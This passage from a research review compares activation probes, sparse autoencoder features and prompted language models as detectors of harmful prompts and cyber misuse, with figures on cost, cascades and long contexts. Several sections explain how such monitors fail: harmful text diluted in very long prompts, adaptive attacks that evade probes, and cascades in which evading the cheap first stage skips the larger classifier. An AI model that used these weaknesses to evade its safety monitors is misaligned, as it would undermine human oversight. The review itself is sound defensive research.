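The costs of 0.1% and 4.25% are illustrative.

The mean probe failed because a dangerous passage may be only a tiny part of a long prompt. Suppose a prompt has 1,000 tokens, of which 990 are harmless with a raw score (w·x + b, before the sigmoid) of −4 each, and ten are dangerous with a raw score of 3 each. The average is −3.93, which gives a final score of 0.019. A completely harmless prompt would get 0.018, so no threshold could usefully separate the two. The moving average also starts at about 0.018, but it rises to 0.49 at the first dangerous token, 0.72 at the second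 and 0.84 at the third. Since the two probes share their weights, the activations contained the necessary information, and averaging over the whole prompt lost it. Kramár and colleagues later had the same problem with long inputs to Gemini.

The suffix probe did no better than the moving average, though it was assumed to need about 30 times as much computation. In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, however, Tillman and Mossing (2025) recommend this kind of probe, combined with a prompt about the task, whenever the operator has enough computing power. Their reasons are that such probes need fewer labelled examples and generalise well. Needing fewer labelled examples was less useful to Cunningham and colleagues, who had 70,000 for training.

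Retraining the last 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers brought no clear improvement over retraining one. Unexpectedly, the retrained-layer classifiers had losses as high as those of much smaller models on data similar to the training set, but did far better than those models on the unfamiliar test prompts. Cunningham and colleagues think this is because the layers underneath came from a larger model, whose representations generalise better. If so, internal methods help partly because they let a detector that needs little extra compute use what a larger model has learned.

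The comparison may understate how well the smaller classifiers could perform. Anthropic trained the underlying models on amounts of text proportional to their size, whereas a company that wanted a cheap, heavily used filter would train a small model for much longer.

### A cheap detector in front of an expensive one

A developer doesn't have to choose between a probe and a large classifier. In a cascade, the probe screens every prompt and passes the suspicious ones to the classifier, which makes the final decision. Cunningham and colleagues calculate the cost as

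cost = cost of first stage + f × cost of second stage

where f is the fraction of harmless prompts that the first stage passes on. They leave harmful prompts out of the calculation because these make up a negligible share of real traffic.

A probe might use 0.1% as much compute as the main model and pass 2% of harmless traffic to a classifier as large as the main model. The total would then be 0.1% + 0.02 × 100%, or 2.1% of the main model's compute. With one retrained layer as the first stage, the total would be 4.25% + 2%, or 6.25%. This explains why the moving-average probe was the best first stage for compute budgets below 5%, although the retrained layer is the better detector and generally did better with larger budgets. With either first stage, the cascade used less than a tenth of the compute needed to run the large classifier on everything, without a significant loss of performance.

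Some cascades did slightly better than the large classifier alone. The two stages make different mistakes, so a first stage that passes on nearly all real attacks can still clear many harmless prompts that the second would have wrongly flagged. But the second stage doesn't check the prompts that the first clears, so it can't catch any attacks among them. In the service with a million conversations, the probe would pass on about 20,000 harmless ones. If it also passed on 98 of the 100 harmful ones, and the classifier caught 95% of those, the cascade would catch about 93. An attacker who found a reliable way to evade the probe would not need to evade the large classifier.

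### High-stakes conversations

McKenzie and colleagues looked for high-stakes conversations, a broader category than misuse that can include a patient asking for medical advice as well as a criminal asking for help. They trained probes on layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B with about 8,000 synthetic messages in English, French, German and Hindi. GPT-4o wrote the messages in pairs with matching tone and length. In one pair, a coastal community asks how to document illegal dumping by a chemical plant, and an anxious teacher asks how to revive pupils' interest in a compost project.

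The six test sets contain 6,461 examples, including medical reports, doctor–patient conversations, social media posts about mental health and attempts to make a model misbehave. Half of the examples are high-stakes. The researchers used GPT-4o to label these sets too, and its labels mostly matched those on hand-labelled samples. They dropped the cases GPT-4o labelled ambiguous, but real traffic includes such cases, so a deployed probe would face a harder task.

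The baselines were six Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The researchers tried four prompts on each model and kept the one that worked best on development data. The choice of prompt affected performance greatly, especially for small models. The researchers also fine-tuned the four smallest models.

The probe's mean AUROC was 0.916, compared with 0.929 for Llama-3.3-70B with a good prompt. On Llama-3.1-8B, a probe scored 0.887 and prompting scored 0.877. Probing a model thus performed nearly the same as prompting it, and a probe needed less than an eight-millionth of the computation used to prompt Llama-3.3-70B.

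At a false positive rate of 1%, the probe's true positive rate was 43%, against 55% for the best text-only method. The prompted Llama-3.1-8B also caught more than the 70-billion-weight model's probe at 1%, despite its lower AUROC. Results also varied between data sets. The probes beat every rival except the prompted Llama-3.3-70B on attempts to elicit harmful answers, but did worse than nearly all rivals on the mental health posts, for reasons McKenzie and colleagues don't know.

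Some of the probe's mistakes came from single words. It classed a question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors as high-stakes, but not after the researchers deleted "emergency". It could also miss a harmful request that used ethical language, such as a call for "responsible money laundering".

Adding as few as 32 labelled examples of the kind of conversation used in the test improved the probe significantly, and with more examples it outperformed the prompted Llama-3.3-70B. Developers should therefore collect such examples if they can. However, McKenzie and colleagues did not give the fine-tuned text classifiers the same examples, so the result doesn't show that probes are better.

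This may also explain a disagreement with Tillman and Mossing, who found that some probes on GPT-4o beat prompting without any such help. McKenzie and colleagues point out that Tillman and Mossing trained on real data closer to their test data. They also believe their own prompted baseline was stronger because they put more work into optimising it.

The cascade in this study instead sends the text classifier the conversations whose probe scores are closest to the median, then averages the two scores. Using the fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 40% of conversations in this way worked as well as using it alone on all of them. The median is a reasonable place to find doubtful cases when half of the conversations are high-stakes. In real traffic, where nearly all conversations might be harmless, this rule would mostly select harmless ones, and McKenzie and colleagues don't recommend it for deployment.

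### Long agent sessions

The models in those studies are now old. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) is the most recent comparison. In it, Alfano, Stein and colleagues built a probe for Beam, a large model developed by their employer, Reflection AI. The probe is designed to detect cyberattacks in agent sessions, in which a model runs commands and uses tools over many steps. A typical session has about 19,000 tokens, and the longest has more than 220,000.

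The design differs from a linear probe in two ways. A small nonlinear network first compresses each activation from 5,120 numbers to 64. A recurrent network then updates a running state of 128 numbers at every token, so the score can reflect earlier messages. The probe has about 350,000 trainable weights.

The training data were also far larger. A language model divided more than 52,000 sessions into passages, each containing one request, action or explanation, and labelled over a million of these passages as harmful or harmless. Passage labels matter because a monitor should react to a harmful request but not to a refusal. When Alfano and colleagues trained similar probes with one label for each session, the probes became slightly better at recognising harmful sessions but much worse at finding the harmful part.

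The rivals were three recent general-purpose models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, all with the same written policy in their prompt. Alfano and colleagues set each detector's thresholds so that it flagged at most 5%, or in a stricter test 1%, of harmless sessions in a separate validation set. These are the results on new sessions for the probe and the two stronger rivals:

| | Probe | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 Flash |
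|---|---|---|---|
| **5% setting** | | | |
| Harmful passages caught | 93.1% | 72.7% | 60.6% |
| Harmless passages flagged | 10.8% | 7.2% | 5.1% |
| Harmful sessions caught | 94.1% | 92.6% | 90.7% |
| Harmless sessions flagged | 5.4% | 5.9% | 5.3% |
| **1% setting** | | | |
| Harmful passages caught | 65.0% | 27.7% | 36.8% |
| Harmless passages flagged | 1.6% | 0.9% | 1.6% |

The paper's main comparison, 93.1% against 72.7%, matches the detectors on harmless sessions. On individual passages, the probe raised more false alarms than Kimi K3, mostly in sessions that contained an attack. It flagged 21% of the harmless passages in harmful sessions and 0.8% of those in harmless sessions. Some of these flags may have been correct, since many of the passages looked harmful when the researchers read them. The stricter setting gives cleaner evidence because the probe and GLM-5.3 Flash flagged the same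 share of harmless passages. In that setting, the probe caught nearly twice as many harmful passages.

The detectors performed almost equally well on whole sessions at the 5% setting. A detector catches a session if it correctly flags any passage in it, so one that misses many passages can still do well. In one test session, a user presented the destruction of a company's billing records as routine "offboarding". The probe flagged the request and the assistant's command, while Kimi K3 flagged neither.

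The text classifiers did better on single requests. Alfano and colleagues tested the detectors on 1,000 harmful and 750 harmless requests from CyberSecEval, a public benchmark. The probe had the highest ordinary AUROC, 0.962, but all three text classifiers outperformed it at false positive rates below 10%. The text classifiers also raised fewer false alarms during legitimate work. Of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, the probe flagged 0.56% at the 5% setting and Kimi K3 flagged 0.03%. The conditions were not quite equal, because the text classifiers judged complete sessions while the probe could raise an alarm at every token.

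The study didn't test a fine-tuned text classifier, so it can't separate the benefit of using activations from that of training on a million labelled examples. The probe was trained on labels produced by the same procedure as the test labels, while the other methods had only the written policy and one attempt at each passage. The probe was still improving at the end of the training data, which suggests that a good part of its success came from the examples.

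Alfano and colleagues also measured how much the probe slowed the model on real hardware. With 64 simultaneous users, running the probe on one of the four chips that served the model reduced output by 4.8% and increased the typical wait for the first token from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Moving the probe to a fifth chip cut the loss of output to 0.6% but required a quarter more hardware.

### Attacks aimed at the detector

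All of these studies use fixed test sets, which can't show what happens when attackers adapt to the detector. The people who attacked Anthropic's models to produce Cunningham and colleagues' test data did not know about the probes and had no access to them. Probes could be more vulnerable than separate classifiers because they read the internal state of the model under attack, and a prompt that changes that state also changes the probe's input.

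Alfano and colleagues replayed successful attacks that an automated attacker had found against Beam. At the 5% setting, the probe reduced the share of attempts that both succeeded and escaped notice from 8.27% to 0.56%. But the attacker had never received feedback from the probe, yet at least one successful attack still went unflagged for 16 of the 88 harmful tasks. Probes can do much worse against an adaptive attack. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, the better probe blocked 89% of plainly worded harmful prompts but none of the prompts from such an attack.

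Fixed tests also leave out attacks that nobody recognised. The 2,500 prompts from Anthropic's attackers were included because another classifier flagged the model's answers as harmful, so the test set would leave out any attack that this classifier also missed.

A good score in a comparison doesn't guarantee a useful alarm. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) finds that a threshold chosen on one dataset doesn't carry over to another, and that probes flagged 29 to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) cites a monitor for AI agents that had an AUROC of 0.94 but made the agents less successful once its warnings triggered interventions.

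## Sparse autoencoders compared with simple probes

Two studies in 2025 tested whether probes that use only a few sparse autoencoder features cope better with unfamiliar prompts than ordinary probes do, and in both the ordinary probes did better. The features had seemed promising because, if they correspond to concepts such as "violence" or "danger", a probe that uses only a few of them should have fewer accidental differences between harmful and harmless training examples to learn. Features have had more success at finding patterns that nobody had thought to look for.

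### Google DeepMind's harmful-intent test

In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (March 2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues describe their attempt to detect harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open models. They labelled a prompt harmful if the user wanted help with something harmful, whether or not a jailbreak got the model to comply. The probes learned from 4,046 prompts and then faced 3,850 unfamiliar ones, which differed in several ways:

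| | Training prompts | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | HarmBench (harmful), Alpaca (harmless) | AdvBench (harmful), a benchmark of prompts that models often refuse by mistake, internal chat data |
| Jailbreaks | Three role-plays and an adversarial suffix | Two other jailbreak prompts |
| Harmless rewrites | Count the words in a text; ignore one item in a list | Repeat a text in capitals; find synonyms for its key words |

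The rewrites keep the original prompt's wording but change what the user asks for, so a detector that reacts only to alarming words will fail on them.

To build a probe on features, the researchers ran each prompt through the model and a sparse autoencoder at layer 20, and usually took each feature's highest value in the prompt. They selected features either by ranking them by the difference between their average values on harmful and harmless prompts, or by training a classifier with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. With the second method, they then retrained the classifier without the penalty on the features that remained. They tried single features and sets of up to 50.

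The ordinary linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. The best single feature could not separate the training prompts properly. A probe with about 20 features separated them and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but it did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar set, which was the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Since the ordinary probe was almost perfect, the features could at best have tied with it, so the test can't show whether they would help on a task where ordinary probes do poorly. The test also had no black-box baseline.

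Smith and colleagues suspected that their autoencoders were at a disadvantage because the training data was general text rather than conversations with the model. They trained some autoencoders on chat data from scratch and fine-tuned others on it. The two methods helped about equally, and fine-tuning closed roughly half the gap between the autoencoders and the probe. Resetting some features so that they could learn chat-specific concepts made no clear difference, and neither did adding the probe's training prompts to the autoencoder's data.

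The team decided to lower the priority of basic research on sparse autoencoders but to keep using them to explore puzzling behaviour. The decision was a step towards a wider change in the team's strategy, and it also reflected other groups' negative results and known faults in the features. The researchers argued that if the technique were a big step forward, convincing successes would be easier to find.

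Marks objected that even a perfect sparse autoencoder might not make a probe with few inputs generalise better. On this view, the experiment tested an assumption about classifiers more than the quality of the features, and a fairer test would let people choose the probe's features by reading their labels. Nanda replied that safety researchers care about the concept of harmful intent, and that such a large gap suggests the features had failed to capture it. The gap is enough reason for an operator to choose the ordinary probe, but it doesn't show whether the features are poor or the model doesn't represent harmful intent as a simple concept.

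### A test on 113 datasets

One task could have been a bad match for sparse autoencoders, so *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested them on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines or the names of basketball players. Nanda also helped lead this study. The sparse autoencoder probes used the 16 or 128 features that differed most between the two classes. The study compared them with five ordinary methods, from logistic regression to small neural networks, all applied to the raw activations. It had no black-box baseline either.

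The comparison simulates a practitioner who tries every available method on validation data and uses the one that scores best. The researchers tested whether making feature probes available improved the final test score. Choosing the method on validation data avoids picking a favourite after seeing the test results. With plenty of balanced data, feature probes scored best on validation data in 14 of the 113 tasks, but including them as an option slightly lowered the average test score.

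The researchers then made conditions harder in ways they expected to favour features. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one class as rare as 5%, and gave up to half of the training examples the wrong label. They also changed the test prompts on eight tasks, for instance by translating them. On average, feature probes did not meaningfully improve results with scarce, imbalanced or mislabelled data, and they often did worse than logistic regression on the changed prompts. Across eight autoencoder designs, newer ones did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant.

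An earlier Anthropic study by Bricken and colleagues found a small advantage for features in detecting biological misuse. Kantamneni and colleagues think a weak baseline may explain it. Their own feature probes at first read only the last token and beat the ordinary probes 2.2% of the time. When they let the feature probes use the highest value from any token, as Bricken and colleagues had, the win rate rose to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% once they added an ordinary probe that learns which tokens to focus on. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that early successes for features repeatedly disappeared when the researchers worked harder on the baseline.

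### Why the features fell short

One likely reason is that the autoencoder loses information. A probe on its features can't use whatever its reconstruction of an activation leaves out. To measure the loss, Smith and colleagues trained an ordinary probe on the reconstructions. On familiar test prompts, it did only about 0.002 worse than a probe on the original activations. On unfamiliar prompts, it did 0.048 worse with the original autoencoder and 0.039 worse with a fine-tuned one. Lost information therefore explains part of the gap, though a test on familiar prompts alone would not have shown this.

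A feature may also track something narrower than its label describes. In the study by Kantamneni and colleagues, a feature labelled "mentions of living rooms" recognised sentences that mention a living room with an AUROC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after translation into French, because it did not respond to the French phrase. Translating or rephrasing a few examples is an easy way to check for this.

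A third possibility is that the probe relies on irrelevant features. Kantamneni and colleagues asked a language model to rank eight features by how relevant their labels were to the task, then removed the least relevant. This is close to the test Marks wanted, except that a language model judged relevance instead of a person. The removal raised the AUROC on changed prompts by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, much less than changing the prompts had lowered it.

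A commenter on the Google DeepMind post suggested that the model might use a concept close to harmful intent but not identical to the one in the benchmark's labels. A sparse autoencoder feature that tracks the model's concept would then score lower than a probe trained on those labels. The commenter proposed predicting the model's behaviour instead, such as whether it will refuse a request after reading part of it.

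Nobody has a list of the true concepts in a real model to compare features with. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore created artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a space of 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, four types of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the true directions and the fourth recovered 43%. The autoencoders found the most common directions and missed the rare ones. This matters for safety because dangerous requests are rare in ordinary text.

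Korznikov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on real models while keeping some of the autoencoders' parts at or near random values. These restricted autoencoders scored almost as well as fully trained ones, with 0.87 against 0.90 for how well labels fit the features and 0.69 against 0.72 for probing. Sensible-looking labels are therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the model's concepts. However, the mildest restriction let each direction turn by up to 37 degrees from its random start, so autoencoders trained under it could still learn a good deal.

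In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) traced the fault mainly to the dictionary, the decoder's list of feature directions. They trained autoencoders on artificial data and tested them on new combinations of familiar concepts. They replaced the encoder with a slower procedure that searches separately for the best sparse description of each activation, but this hardly helped. When they gave the same procedure the true directions instead of the learned ones, a classifier using its output was about 97% accurate on the new combinations.

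They then learned a dictionary for Gemma-2-2B with an older, slower method and tested it on eight text-classification tasks. Average accuracy was 95.8%, compared with 95.6% for an ordinary probe and 94.6% for a standard sparse autoencoder. This slightly weakens the 2025 conclusion, because it suggests that sparse descriptions can be as accurate as raw activations. But the gain over the ordinary probe was only 0.2 percentage points, the test texts resembled the training texts, and none of the tasks concerned safety.

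*Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (2026) reports a larger gain for a method that finds safety features a prompt has suppressed. A classifier using three measures for each of 50 features separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.788, compared with 0.546 for a difference-in-means direction. But that direction is a weak baseline. Smith and colleagues' trained probe was nearly perfect on a similar task, so the new method needs a comparison with a probe trained on the same prompts. Stronger baselines have also mattered for interventions. In *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) found that changing sparse features seemed to work better than ordinary steering, but ordinary steering did better when they matched the conditions.

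### Finding patterns nobody specified

In all these tests, the researchers knew what they wanted to detect. In the position paper *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue that this explains most of the failures. Someone who can name a concept can collect examples and train a probe, or describe the concept to a language model. They cite a study by Wu and colleagues that covered 500 concepts and did include black-box baselines. Prompting a language model worked better than using sparse features, both for detecting the concepts and for making a model write about them.

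Farrell and colleagues tried to remove knowledge about bioweapons by holding related sparse autoencoder features at fixed values. According to Kantamneni and colleagues, this too was less effective than existing methods. Smith and colleagues saw more promise in similar work on image generators.

Features may be more useful when the question is open, such as how one model's answers differ from another's. An autoencoder provides thousands of candidate answers, and researchers can check the promising ones against the text, so an unreliable feature may waste their time but need not mislead them. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this against black-box baselines in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*. Smith and Nanda, who had reported the negative results, were co-authors.

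Jiang and colleagues passed texts through Llama 3.3 70B and recorded which of about 61,000 labelled autoencoder features were active. Llama only processed the texts, so they could come from any other model. To compare models, they looked for features that were more common in one model's answers. The baseline was a language model that read pairs of answers, proposed differences and then summarised or grouped them. A language model checked the answers and confirmed that the differences found using features were larger on average. For example, Grok-4 clarified ambiguous questions more often than nine other leading models. The baseline used two to eight times as many tokens, but this comparison leaves out training the autoencoder.

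In another experiment, the researchers hid ten texts with odd combinations, such as Croatian with many emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. The features revealed the combinations, while the language model found them in some runs but missed them when the texts were in a different order. The features also revealed that answers to certain maths problems in the training data of Tulu-3, an open model, contained the phrase "I hope it is correct". The language-model baseline missed this pattern. Tests on new prompts showed that Tulu-3 had learned to use the phrase and sometimes added it to answers to programming questions. To limit costs, the researchers mostly used Gemini 2.5 Flash as their language model, and a stronger model might do better.

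*Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) also compared autoencoder features with text-only methods, using each to look for properties of a text that predict an outcome, such as whether a headline attracts clicks. Features led to more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model or counting short word sequences, and human raters found those hypotheses more helpful.

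The evidence for sparse autoencoders is weaker when the task is spotting misleading cues in training data. Smith and colleagues noticed that a feature for question marks separated their harmless prompts from their harmful ones, because only the harmless set contained questions. They corrected this before training, which also helped the ordinary probe. Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar flaw in a dataset of human and AI writing, where the AI texts more often ended in a full stop. They could find it just as well by running an ordinary probe over a large collection of text and looking at where it scored highest. Counting punctuation marks would probably have exposed both flaws.

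Features can also help to remove a cue once someone has found it, and Marks, Rager and colleagues designed SHIFT for this purpose. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* describes one run of a simpler method, deleting gendered words. A classifier trained after the deletion was 92.7% accurate on unbiased data, compared with 89% for one trained on unbiased data from the start. SHIFT might have an advantage when the cue is a tone or a line of argument rather than a set of words, because deletion is hard to apply in those cases.

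## Tests on inputs unlike the training data

A probe can score almost perfectly in testing and still fail in real use, because researchers usually test it on prompts from the same sources as its training prompts. Real users write much longer messages, work up to a request over several turns, and use phrasings that are missing from the test prompts. Researchers call this difference between training data and later inputs a distribution shift. When Google DeepMind tested probes for Gemini, the simplest one missed 14% of short requests for help with a cyberattack, but 99% of such requests inside very long prompts. A better design missed 3% of the requests in long prompts, but other shifts were harder to handle.

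### Why held-out scores mislead

The usual way to test a classifier is to set aside some labelled examples, train on the rest and measure accuracy on the ones set aside. *False Sense of Security* shows that a probe can do well on this test and still miss most harmful prompts from other collections. The researchers trained probes on seven open models, each time using one collection of harmful prompts and one of harmless prompts. Accuracy was above 98% on set-aside prompts from the same two collections, but never exceeded 44% on harmful prompts from two others, HarmBench and AdvBench. Using a larger model didn't help, as one probe on Llama-3.1-70B fell from 99.4% to 0.5% on HarmBench and 0.4% on AdvBench.

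To find out what the probes had learned, the researchers used GPT-4o to replace the harmful content of each prompt while keeping its structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged most of these harmless questions, so their accuracy was 8% to 37%. When GPT-4o reworded the same questions, accuracy rose to 83% to 100%, which showed that the probes had mostly learned how harmful prompts are phrased.

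These figures are accuracies at a single threshold, which leaves some doubt about why the probes failed. If the new prompts all received lower scores, the probe might still rank harmful prompts above harmless ones, and a new threshold would restore its accuracy. The probes were also trained on unusually narrow data and read only the last token at the last layer. A developer would use more varied data and a better design, as Google DeepMind did.

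### A harmful line in a million tokens

Kramár and colleagues trained probes on activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash, using about 3,200 examples. Nearly all were short, and only 41 were conversations with several turns. The researchers then tested the probes on nine kinds of prompt, four harmless and five harmful, each chosen to differ from the training data in some way.

The harmless long prompts were ordinary coding requests surrounded by code from public repositories. They averaged more than 900,000 tokens, close to Gemini's limit. The long attacks were built similarly, with the harmful request at the beginning, at the end or just before the last repository.

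The mean linear probe dilutes a short harmful passage, as it did in Anthropic's tests, and far more so at this length. Suppose a harmful request takes up 50 tokens out of 900,000, each harmful token has a raw score of 3, and each harmless token has a raw score of −4. The average is then

−4 + 7 × 50/900,000 = −3.9996

which is practically the same as for a harmless prompt. To bring the average up to zero, each harmful token would need a score of about 72,000.

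Training on long prompts is one remedy, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The activations don't fit in the memory of the chips that train the probe, so the researchers had to keep moving data in and out. They therefore looked for designs that could learn from short prompts and still work on long ones.

Detectors that read only text also miss more attacks when prompts are long. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the smallest of the language models in the study, missed 11% of short attacks and 55% of long ones. *LongGuard* (2026) describes a way to test whether such failures come from the prompt's length or from the smaller share of harmful text in it. One set of test prompts surrounds a harmful passage with neutral text, which lengthens the prompt and reduces the harmful share. Another repeats the harmful passage until the prompt is just as long, so any failures must come from length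 alone.

### Better ways to combine token scores

The new designs first pass each token's activation x_j through a small neural network, which produces a shorter list of numbers, y_j. They differ in how they turn these lists into one score for the prompt.

An attention probe takes a weighted average, and it learns the weights. It has several "heads", each with two learned lists of numbers, q_h and v_h. For head h, the product v_h·y_j measures how harmful token j looks, and exp(q_h·y_j) determines how much that token counts:

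score = Σ_h [ Σ_j exp(q_h·y_j) × (v_h·y_j) / Σ_j exp(q_h·y_j) ]

Giving harmful tokens more weight helps with moderately long prompts. If each of 50 harmful tokens counts 400 times as much as an ordinary token, together they carry 95% of the weight in a 1,000-token prompt, but only about 2% in a 900,000-token prompt, where their signal is still diluted.

MultiMax removes the average. Each head picks the token with the highest value, and the probe adds up the results:

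score = Σ_h max_j (v_h·y_j)

Harmless text can no longer dilute a harmful passage, but each extra token adds another chance of a false alarm. If one harmless token in a million got a very high score, about 59% of harmless prompts with 900,000 tokens would contain at least one such token.

The rolling-window probe is a compromise. It takes an attention-weighted average over each run of ten consecutive tokens and reports the highest of these averages. With α_j for the attention weight of token j and v_j for its value, the average for the window ending at token t, and the head's score, are

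v̄_t = Σ α_j v_j / Σ α_j, for j from t − 9 to t

score = max_t v̄_t

A harmful passage only has to stand out from the text around it, however long the prompt is. The probe usually averages a stray high value on one token with nine others, but that value can still dominate the average if its attention weight is large. Kramár and colleagues chose this design, with ten heads, as their "selected probe".

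| Probe | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Mean linear | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Rolling window (selected) | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% |

The moving-average probe, which also takes a maximum, missed few long attacks but flagged 14% of the long harmless prompts. The last row of the table shows that an attention probe can handle long prompts if it is trained on some. The selected probe performed nearly as well without the extra training.

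None of this makes the probes slow to run. An attention probe might seem to need all earlier tokens whenever a new one arrives, but it can update a running average A instead:

A_(n+1) = A_n + β × (v_(n+1) − A_n)

where β is the new token's share of all the attention weight so far. The probe has to remember only the average and the total weight for each head. A rolling-window probe needs the last ten tokens as well.

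The best design depends on the inputs an operator expects. On a set of ordinary classification tasks with test texts similar to the training texts, the plain attention probe did as well as any of the new designs. Its median AUROC was 0.975, compared with 0.944 for logistic regression. The windows and maximums are useful because the prompts get longer.

A probe that uses only the highest-scoring window can still be too sensitive to isolated technical terms. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, worked on this problem in biology and chemistry, where experts use many of the same words as people seeking weapons. Their probe instead averages the eight highest-scoring windows of 16 tokens. Training also penalizes the probe when the scores of suspicious windows in a harmless conversation vary widely. At a false positive rate of 1%,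 He and colleagues report a true positive rate about 36% better than that of strong earlier probes.

Requiring eight windows does not bring back the dilution problem, because the windows overlap and a single passage of 23 tokens can supply all eight. However, the weapons-related conversations in this study averaged about 3,000 tokens, and nobody has shown that the method keeps false alarms low in conversations of a million tokens. On the general high-stakes conversations that McKenzie and colleagues collected, which averaged only about 300 tokens, the method improved on the closest earlier design by about one percentage point or less.

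*Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (2026) recommends two changes to another kind of detector, which compares a prompt's activations with those of stored examples. The detector should sample activations every 256 tokens and compare long prompts with long examples. Neither change requires the language model to process the prompt again.

### Probes against Gemini itself

Kramár and colleagues compared their probes with three Gemini models that read the same prompts and followed a fixed instruction to detect attacks. To rank the detectors, they combined the nine error rates into one number. The totals they report correspond to

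error = (50F + 5M + 2H) / 57

where F is the average false positive rate on ordinary prompts, M is the average share of attacks missed, and H is the average false positive rate on harmless security questions. The large weight on F reflects how rare attacks are in real traffic. The small weight on H reflects a judgement that an occasional false alarm about a security question is acceptable.

| Detector | Ordinary prompts flagged (F) | Attacks missed (M) | Security questions flagged (H) | Weighted error |
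|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5% | 11.5% | 16.9% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 19.0% | 9.9% | 2.21% |
| Selected probe | 1.0% | 16.5% | 9.1% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.5% | 29.3% | 20.1% | 3.71% |
| Mean linear probe | 0.8% | 58.8% | 9.8% | 6.18% |

The selected probe was thus better than Flash Lite and somewhat worse than the two larger models, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost of running one. One of the other claims Kramár and colleagues make is not supported by their results. They write that a rolling-window probe that uses MultiMax when it scores new prompts outperforms all the language models, but its error was 2.50%, higher than that of both Flash and Pro.

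The order changes with the weights. The researchers originally gave missed attacks a weight of 1 instead of 5. With that weight, the selected probe has an error of 0.88%, against 0.94% for Pro and 1.32% for Flash. The probe's threshold is higher in this case, which reduces false alarms but increases the share of long attacks it misses from 3% to 10%. The language models gave plain verdicts with no threshold to adjust, so their rates of false alarms and missed attacks stayed the same.

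The single number also hides large differences between the test sets. The selected probe missed 3.0% of long attacks, compared with 6.1% for Flash, and 2.4% of known jailbreaks, compared with 8.7%. But it missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns, while Flash missed 14%. The probe's training data included only 41 such conversations, so more examples would probably help. It also missed 42% of prompts adapted to avoid detection, compared with 21% for Flash and 34% for Pro. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success rate of attackers who adapt.

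The researchers made a reasonable effort to give the language models a good instruction. They tried eight alternatives, and none reduced both false alarms and missed attacks. But they did not fine-tune a text classifier on the probe's training examples, so the study can't show whether one would have handled the shifts better than a probe.

Random variation in training makes small differences between designs hard to interpret. For each design, the researchers trained 100 probes from different random starting points and kept the one with the lowest validation error. This lowered the typical design's error by 0.3 percentage points, while switching from the mean linear probe to the best design lowered error by 3.9 points. The top designs were statistically indistinguishable.

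One of those designs came from AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score best. It started from an attention probe, tried about 2,500 variations and arrived on its own at a design similar to MultiMax. Its final probe had an error of 2.53%. The improvement was smaller on the test data than during the search, partly because the system had also selected probes that scored well due to lucky random starts.

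### Sending doubtful cases to a language model

A probe's mistakes tend to fall near its threshold, so Kramár and colleagues also tried two thresholds. Prompts that score below the lower one are treated as harmless, those above the upper one are treated as attacks, and only those in between go to a language model. In the cascade that Cunningham and colleagues tested, the second stage checked everything the probe flagged, but here a harmless prompt that scores above the upper threshold is treated as an attack without a second check.

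To choose the thresholds, the researchers start with a system that sends every prompt to the language model. They then sort the prompts by probe score and calculate what happens if the probe takes over from the bottom. If it clears the k lowest-scoring prompts, the added error is

L(k) = Σ (loss if the probe clears prompt i − loss if the language model decides)

summed over those k prompts. They do the same from the top, for prompts that the probe would flag. At each step, they hand over prompts from whichever end adds less error for each call to the language model that it saves. The added error can be negative, because the probe is sometimes right where the language model is wrong.

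The selected probe and Flash together had a lower error than either alone when about 8% of cases went to Flash. (An appendix gives about 3% for the same setting.) The researchers also report a setting that beats Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. Sending more cases than the best setting required made the results worse, and the probe worked better with Flash than with the more expensive Pro.

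The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the cost saving is better established than the gain in accuracy. The researchers identified the best setting from the test results, which may slightly overstate its performance. Attacks were far more common in the test than in real traffic, so the share of doubtful cases could be quite different in actual use.

### Leaving out one dataset at a time

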